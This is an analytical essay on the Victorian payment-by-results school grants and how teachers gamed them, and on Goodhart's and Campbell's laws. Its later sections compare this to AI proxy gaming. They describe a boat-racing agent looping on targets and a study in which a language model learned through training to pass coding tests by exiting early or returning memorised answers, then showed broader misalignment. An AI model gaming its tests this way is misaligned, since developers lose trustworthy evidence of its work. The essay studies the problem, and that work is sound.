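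People disagreed about which of these practices were cheating. F. H. Spencer, whose memoir Rapple quotes, recalled copying down the inspector's arithmetic questions and sending them to friends in other schools. Spencer and his colleagues considered this "cricket", so long as nobody told the inspector a plain lie. One inspector called it fraud. In 1879 another inspector, Mr. Tremenheere, caught pupils copying in 46 of the 210 departments for older children he visited.

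The incentive to get rid of weak pupils became stronger in 1882. Under the 1862 rules, a child who failed everything merely earned nothing in the examination. From 1882, the grant for reading, writing and arithmetic depended on the school's overall pass rate, at a penny a head for each percentage point. In the hypothetical school, which has 70 candidates and 23 failures, removing one child who would fail all three subjects raises the pass rate from 89 to 90 per cent. This earns the school another penny for each of the 100 children in average attendance, or 8s. 4d. Mr. Fitch, a senior inspector, told the Cross Commission that teachers had previously wanted to present as many children as possible, but that after 1882 it paid them to withdraw those likely to fail.

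Until 1882 a child normally needed 250 attendances to be examined, which tempted teachers to falsify the register for a promising pupil or to let a weak one fall short. The department tried to prevent this with a new Code, which required schools to present nearly every child who had been on the register for the last 22 weeks of the school year. One witness agreed that this had removed the old temptation, but another explained how it could encourage teachers to get a weak child's name taken off the register.

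The inspectors were divided, as they had been in the 1860s. Canon Warburton said teachers were much more likely to attend to children who would be examined individually, and he could suggest no other basis for the grant. Mr. Sharpe, a chief inspector, thought the best teachers practically ignored the standards until the last two or three months, and that inspectors could easily tell when weak candidates had been removed. Good schools usually passed 85 to 95 per cent in the basic subjects, so little of their money was at risk.

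The most useful evidence came from outside the examination. Mr. MacCarthy, headmaster of a Birmingham grammar school, had taught many picked pupils from elementary schools and found that they constantly disappointed him because they did not want to know the reason for a rule. He thought this failing was worse in children who had been through "the drilling of the Code" than in others, and he blamed payment by results. His comparison is weak, because the two groups probably differed in their homes as well as their schools, and some scholarship pupils eventually did brilliantly. The commissioners also heard from various sources that many children lost what they had learned with "extraordinary rapidity" after leaving school. This is what one would expect if schools had prepared them for the day of the examination, although children had always forgotten lessons.

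The commissioners concluded unanimously that payment by results was "carried too far" and "too rigidly applied". But they refused to end the link between grants and examinations, because they did not believe Parliament would keep voting so much money without some evidence of the results. Lowe had made the same argument in 1862, and his critics had still not answered it to the commission's satisfaction.

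### What historians have made of it

Rapple, the harshest of the modern critics, read the inspectors' annual reports from 1862 to 1897 and called the system "essentially misguided, anti-educational, illiberal". He argued that a better one could be found on the Continent. Inspectors with very different opinions described the same tricks, so the reports are good evidence of what teachers did. They are weaker evidence of how much children learned, because the inspectors had no independent measure of it.

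Rapple also sets out the views of two historians who were kinder to the Code. D. W. Sylvester, in a 1974 book on Lowe, thought the scheme should be judged by the conditions of its time and did not deserve condemnation on all sides. John Hurt wrote in 1971 that it was difficult to see how the department could have solved its administrative problems without some objective test. He also wrote that the largely secular syllabus helped the state break the religious societies' monopoly of schooling in 1870. Hurt's points are mostly about government, and they could be correct even if the children learned to read from only one book. The main disagreement with Rapple is over whether the department had a workable alternative. Rapple's appeal to the Continent does not settle this, since Lowe had to work with schools that belonged to religious societies and a Parliament that wanted evidence of what its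 money achieved.

Mitch (2010), in *Did high stakes testing policies result in divergence or convergence*, found that differences in educational performance between counties narrowed over the thirty years of the scheme, which fits Lowe's aim of bringing up the worst schools. But the economists Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, in a passage quoted in *Innovative education financing modalities from 1862* (2015), point out that without figures from before the reform it is hard to know whether the reform caused the narrowing. Counties might have been converging already, and much else changed in those thirty years, including the creation of schools run by elected boards after 1870.

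Pass rates also depended on local wealth and politics. In *Landed Elites and Education Provision in England and Wales*, Goñi (2016) found that between 1870 and 1899, counties where a few people owned most of the land raised less money for schools and built fewer of them, and that their pupils were less likely to pass as a result. Schools therefore lost some money through failures because local ratepayers were reluctant to fund education.

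There is strong evidence that schools gamed the scheme, but only poor evidence of how it affected learning. More children probably got some attention in the three basic subjects, and on Rapple's reading of the reports they probably became more accurate at simple sums. It is not known how many more could read an unfamiliar page.

### How the scheme ended

The government dismantled payment by results gradually. In 1875 it began paying for some subjects, such as grammar and geography, according to how well a whole class did. The Cross commissioners found that most of the evidence was against keeping the 1882 merit grant in its existing form for older children.

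The decisive change came with the Code of 1890, which replaced the separate grants for reading, writing and arithmetic with a single grant of 12s. 6d. or 14s. per child. The inspector chose the rate, and the difference was worth £7 10s. to a school of 100 children. Inspectors could also test a sample of at least a third of the children in these subjects instead of examining every child. From 1895 they could replace the annual examination of a satisfactory school with visits without notice, usually two a year, and examine only the schools they had doubts about. The system had ended by 1897. Sampling and surprise visits made it harder to prepare for an inspection, as random selection had done before 1862. *Payment by Results in Nineteenth-Century British Education* (2016), which draws on A. J. Marcham's articles of 1979 and 1981 about rival interpretations of the Code, treats the episode as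 a study in how priorities change.

The Australian colony of Victoria is a useful comparison because it adopted payment by results in 1864 without England's cuts. According to DEHANZ, a dictionary of educational history in Australia and New Zealand, Victoria's spending on education rose after the change. Teachers kept a fixed salary, and the results bonus averaged about a tenth of their total income, including school fees. Victoria tied its standards to age, as Lowe had wanted, and paid for grammar and geography as well as the three basic subjects.

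A royal commission of 1866–67 heard much the same complaints. Critics said that teachers taught only the examined subjects, and those only to the minimum, crammed their pupils, and concentrated on children likely to earn them money. Supporters said that children attended more regularly and teachers worked harder. These were opinions rather than measurements, and most teachers opposed the system, but the complaints suggest that cramming could occur without cuts and that even a fairly small bonus could encourage it. Two later commissions repeated many of these criticisms. Victoria abolished the payments in 1906, when nowhere else in the English-speaking world still used them.

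## From school grants to AI: Muller's reading and the proxy-gaming analogy

More than a century after Lowe's scheme ended, the historian Jerry Muller wrote about it in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), a short book about the harm organisations do when they pay and rank people by numbers. According to Porchlight Books' review of the book, Muller came to the subject as chair of a university history department, after requests for statistics had begun to take up the time he needed for research and teaching.

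### Metric fixation

Stefan Collini, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in November 2018, quotes Muller's definition of metric fixation. It is the belief that standardised numbers can and should replace judgment built on experience and talent, that publishing the numbers ensures that institutions do their job, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward and punish them according to their numbers. Muller calls this a fixation because people go on believing it even when the results are bad.

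Muller does not object to measurement itself. In an article adapted from the book, he contrasts surgeons who compare their results to learn from one another with surgeons whose results affect their reputation and income (Muller, 2018). Some in the second group respond by refusing difficult patients. Lowe, who wanted to motivate schools partly through hope and fear, knowingly chose the second kind of measurement.

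Lowe is an imperfect example of metric fixation. He distrusted the inspectors' judgment and tied money to results, but he called the three subjects a minimum, and the final Code kept the inspector's general report. He also could not have ignored bad results in 1862, because the scheme had not yet produced any. The officials who tied the grant to the overall pass rate in 1882, after two decades of complaints from inspectors, fit the definition better. Even they were not obviously fixated, since they had a reason to keep a poor measure. The Cross commissioners doubted that Parliament would go on voting the grant without evidence of results.

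### Whose founding case?

Porchlight's reviewer writes that the idea of metric fixation "can be traced back to" Lowe, and reports Arnold's warning that payment by results would take money from the schools and pupils that needed it most. That objection would hold even if every teacher taught honestly, because poor children who missed school would still earn their schools less. Arnold later raised a separate objection, reporting that children recited a memorised book, and this practice is what makes the Code a case of proxy gaming.

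Muller had already made much of his argument without either man in *The Costs of Accountability*, his 2015 essay in The American Interest. The essay begins its history with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who wanted managers to plan and control every step of factory work. It then turns to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who used counts of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Other readers of *The Tyranny of Metrics* also start with Taylor. A writer for The Deductible (2019), a health care site, calls Taylorism "ground zero". Gene Callahan, reviewing the book for the Kirk Center, calls it an early form of metric fixation and does not mention Lowe. "Founding case" therefore looks like a reader's label, and Muller's argument does not depend on it.

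The Code is more useful to Muller as a precedent. His main modern example from schools is No Child Left Behind, the American law of 2001 that penalised schools whose pupils did not make enough progress in yearly tests. Muller's essay describes teachers taking time from history, art and music, schools reclassifying weak pupils as disabled so that their scores would not count, and some teachers altering answers. Test scores in primary schools rose only slightly, and no faster than before the law. Victorian teachers had done similar things under the Code, which suggests that paying for measured results, rather than anything peculiar to modern management, produces the tricks.

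The precedent fits less well with part of Muller's account of why metrics became popular. In the essay he argues that an established upper class tends to trust its own judgment, while newer and less secure elites look for objective criteria. Yet an established upper class still largely governed England in 1862, when it introduced payment by results. His other explanation, that people turn to numbers when they distrust institutions, fits much better, because Lowe did not believe the inspectors' glowing reports.

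Collini makes the serious criticism that Muller does not engage with the large technical literature on metrics. He suggests that specialists may feel Muller picks examples to grab attention and does not explore whether more careful procedures would have prevented the harm. Callahan, who admires the book, also finds some of the case studies "a little skimpy", with four pages on philanthropy and five on the military. A collection of failures cannot show how often metrics fail. Lowe's Code is also easy to use as an attention-grabbing example, because the tricks make good stories while the evidence on what children learned is poor. The sampling and surprise visits of the 1890s were the sort of more careful procedure that Collini's specialists would want to discuss.

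Collini also thinks Muller says too little about power, since managers often use metrics to control people whose work they do not fully understand. Lowe's Code supports Collini's point, because it ended teachers' position as salaried public servants and left their pay to managers, who judged them by their pupils' passes.

### Three laws and an examination

Arnold had no name for what he described. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, unintentionally supplied one in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He was making a technical point. The newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that, given his job, he could not have meant that targets are a bad idea in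 general.

At about the same time, the social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) says that Goodhart and Campbell noticed the problem independently.

Campbell's law fits the Code better than Goodhart's original sentence, which applies to an observed regularity. In 1862 nobody had established how closely passes in the new examination followed a child's ability to read, because Lowe never tried it without money attached. The link was only an assumption, and it failed. Campbell's law also covers damage to the thing being measured, and Arnold's worst complaint was about the teaching rather than the statistics.

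The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was discussing examinations, and wrote that the more an upper second-class degree becomes what everyone expects, the less it distinguishes one student from another. She credited Keith Hoskin, a historian of examinations and accounting, with describing this as Goodhart's law in a 1996 essay.

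The link between Goodhart's law and the history of examinations goes back before Lowe. In passages that the blog Unintended Consequences quotes, Strathern describes a 1792 proposal to mark every answer numerically, so that examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". Once people could measure performance, they could set targets for it. She dates the phrase "the awful idea of accountability", which Hoskin took for his title, to around 1800.

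Her example is milder than Arnold's, though. If every student earns an upper second honestly, the grade no longer distinguishes between them but is still accurate for each one. The same happened in good Victorian schools, where most children passed. Arnold charged that many individual passes were false.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures called Goodhart's law into four groups. In the simplest, which they call regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck, so the chosen cases will be worse on average than their scores suggest. This happened under the Code without any gaming, since some children passed because they were given an easy sentence and others failed because they were shy.

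In the extremal kind, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge becomes unreliable in a storm beyond its design limits. In the causal kind, the person in charge changes something that breaks the link between measure and goal. One of their examples is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Scores on two tests may then no longer correlate, much as pupils' ability to read the school's book stopped indicating whether they could read an unfamiliar one.

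They classify the case as adversarial when the teacher is an agent responding to somebody else's rule. Where the rule works through rewards, they call the result a cobra effect, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The authority adds its own measure to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds and changes another cause of the measure, one the authority had ignored or assumed to be constant.

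In Lowe's schools, a child might also read a page of the set book fluently because they had memorized it. A child who read a page fluently could probably read as long as teachers had no reason to spend a year on one short book, but the grant gave them a reason.

An example with invented numbers shows when a teacher would drill children on the set book instead of teaching them to read. Suppose an hour of proper teaching adds one point to a child's reading and one to the examination mark, while an hour of drill adds three points to the mark and nothing to the reading. A teacher who values a point on the mark at 1 and a point of reading at *c* gets *c* + 1 from an hour of teaching and 3 from an hour of drill, and so prefers drill if *c* is less than 2. A fairly conscientious teacher might therefore still drill, and a manager who raised the value of the mark by threatening dismissal would make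 drill more likely.

Removing weak pupils from the register after 1882 changed which children were counted but not how well they read. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this separately, as a non-causal cobra effect. But all these responses depended on people knowing the rule and adapting to it. Gary Saul Morson makes the general point in *Foes of Judgment*, his review of Muller in The American Scholar, where he writes that people, unlike atoms, know the theories that explain them and change their behaviour in response.

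### Models that game their tests

AI systems also change in response to the measures people apply to them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces proxy gaming with standardised tests, which can lead students to learn how to pass without learning the material. Its next example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a reward for each rat's tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. It then describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent in 2016. The agent scored points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it stayed in one place and hit three of the targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire as it did so.

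Another of their examples is hospital software that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software rated a white patient and a much sicker black patient as equally at risk. The Code is more like the boat race than this case, in which the proxy was bad from the start and nobody had to game it.

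Manheim and Garrabrant do not mention Lowe, and neither do Hendrycks and colleagues in their discussion of proxy gaming. The comparison between Lowe's Code and AI does not seem to be established in writing on alignment, and it rests on the general example of school tests.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when people optimise a language model against a second model that stands in for the true standard of quality. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the second model may learn to reward length, and the answers then grow longer without getting better. Active manipulation of the proxy would be a closer parallel to what happened under the Revised Code. The researchers thought at the time that their models were not powerful enough to do this, but that later systems might be.

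By 2026 a fairly ordinary model could learn to exploit flawed tests in a short training run. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that they were wrong and a correct program would fail. A program could still pass by exiting before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers without solving the problem. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They did five runs of 24 training steps each. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so nearly 100 per cent of the time by the end. As a control, they trained it on a version with the loopholes closed.

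The figure shows how quickly a reward can make a trick regular behavior once the model has found it. It does not show how often models cheat in normal use, because the instructions hinted at both tricks and honest work could not pass.

Models that had learned the tricks in coding also showed more misaligned behaviour on other tests, including one that gave them a chance to frame a human colleague for a regulatory violation. The increase largely disappeared when the training instructions told the model that exploiting the coding tests was acceptable, although it went on exploiting them. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described such exploits as helpful to developers. The model came to speak well of the exploits, but after the coding runs it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents,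 scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36.

### Where the comparison holds

The closest match is between a child who has memorised the set book and a program that returns memorised answers. In both cases the examiner fixed the test in advance. Programmers, like Lowe, want precise tests. They want them so that a computer can mark thousands of answers without supervision, but precision also makes it possible to prepare only for the test.

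Arnold's unseen book from the inspector's pocket would also work on such a program, because fresh test inputs would expose memorised answers. Engineers call it overfitting when a model does well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law. Fresh inputs would not stop a program that exits before the tests begin, since that trick works whatever the tests contain. Victorian inspectors had the same difficulty with copying, because a child who can see a neighbour's slate can pass on unfamiliar sums. Unseen material therefore guards only against memorisation, and an examiner also has to secure the way the test is run.

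There is less evidence that a model will game each patch in turn. In the schools, the 1867 Minute paid for geography and history, and within two years Arnold was finding children crammed in those subjects too. Muller calls this pattern a rule cascade, in which an organisation adds rules to stop people gaming its measures and the rules slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar from AI, since any proxy may have loopholes its designers have not thought of. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the loopholes worked, but the researchers had chosen the loopholes themselves and knew where they were. A developer with a large collection of tests usually would not know this.

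### Where it strains

The model could correspond to the teacher, who responded to the incentive, or to the child, whose abilities the year's drill shaped. In AI training, an automatic procedure does the shaping, without any understanding of what the tests are for.

Teachers understood that the state wanted children to read, and many of them wanted it too, but they drilled because their wages depended on passes. In the worked example, *c* stood for how much a teacher cared about reading. A reward that counts only passed tests has nothing corresponding to *c*, so any concern for working code has to come from the model's earlier training or from something else the developers add. A model may well be able to explain what a test is for, as the 2026 experiment suggests, but it doesn't depend on wages, so fear of poverty explains gaming by Victorian teachers but not by models.

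Reinforcement learning also changes the model itself, making the rewarded behaviour more likely even after the rewards stop. The grant gave a teacher a reason to drill, and in principle he could stop when that reason disappeared. Jose and Stastny's results outside coding suggest that the change to the model may extend beyond the task. The nearest Victorian parallel is perhaps the scholarship boys in Birmingham who did not want to know the reason for a rule, but that evidence was weak.

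Developers have more control over their tests than the department had. School managers could hold an inspector to the wording of the Code, but a model cannot hold its developers to any such terms. They can replace the tests overnight, keep them secret, or throw away a run that passed in the wrong way. Arnold could not test pupils from the book in his pocket, but engineers can give a model an unseen test whenever they like. They more often have trouble noticing that something has gone wrong.

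The Code is also a poor example of designers taken by surprise, because Lowe had foreseen several ways of cheating and accepted that other subjects would lose time. By contrast, the boat that went round in circles surprised the people who trained it, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. This difference is shrinking, because AI researchers now expect gaming and sometimes build loopholes to study it. Expecting it helped Lowe deal with the tricks he had thought of, at least where Parliament let him keep the remedy, but he does not seem to have planned for a child who could read only one book.
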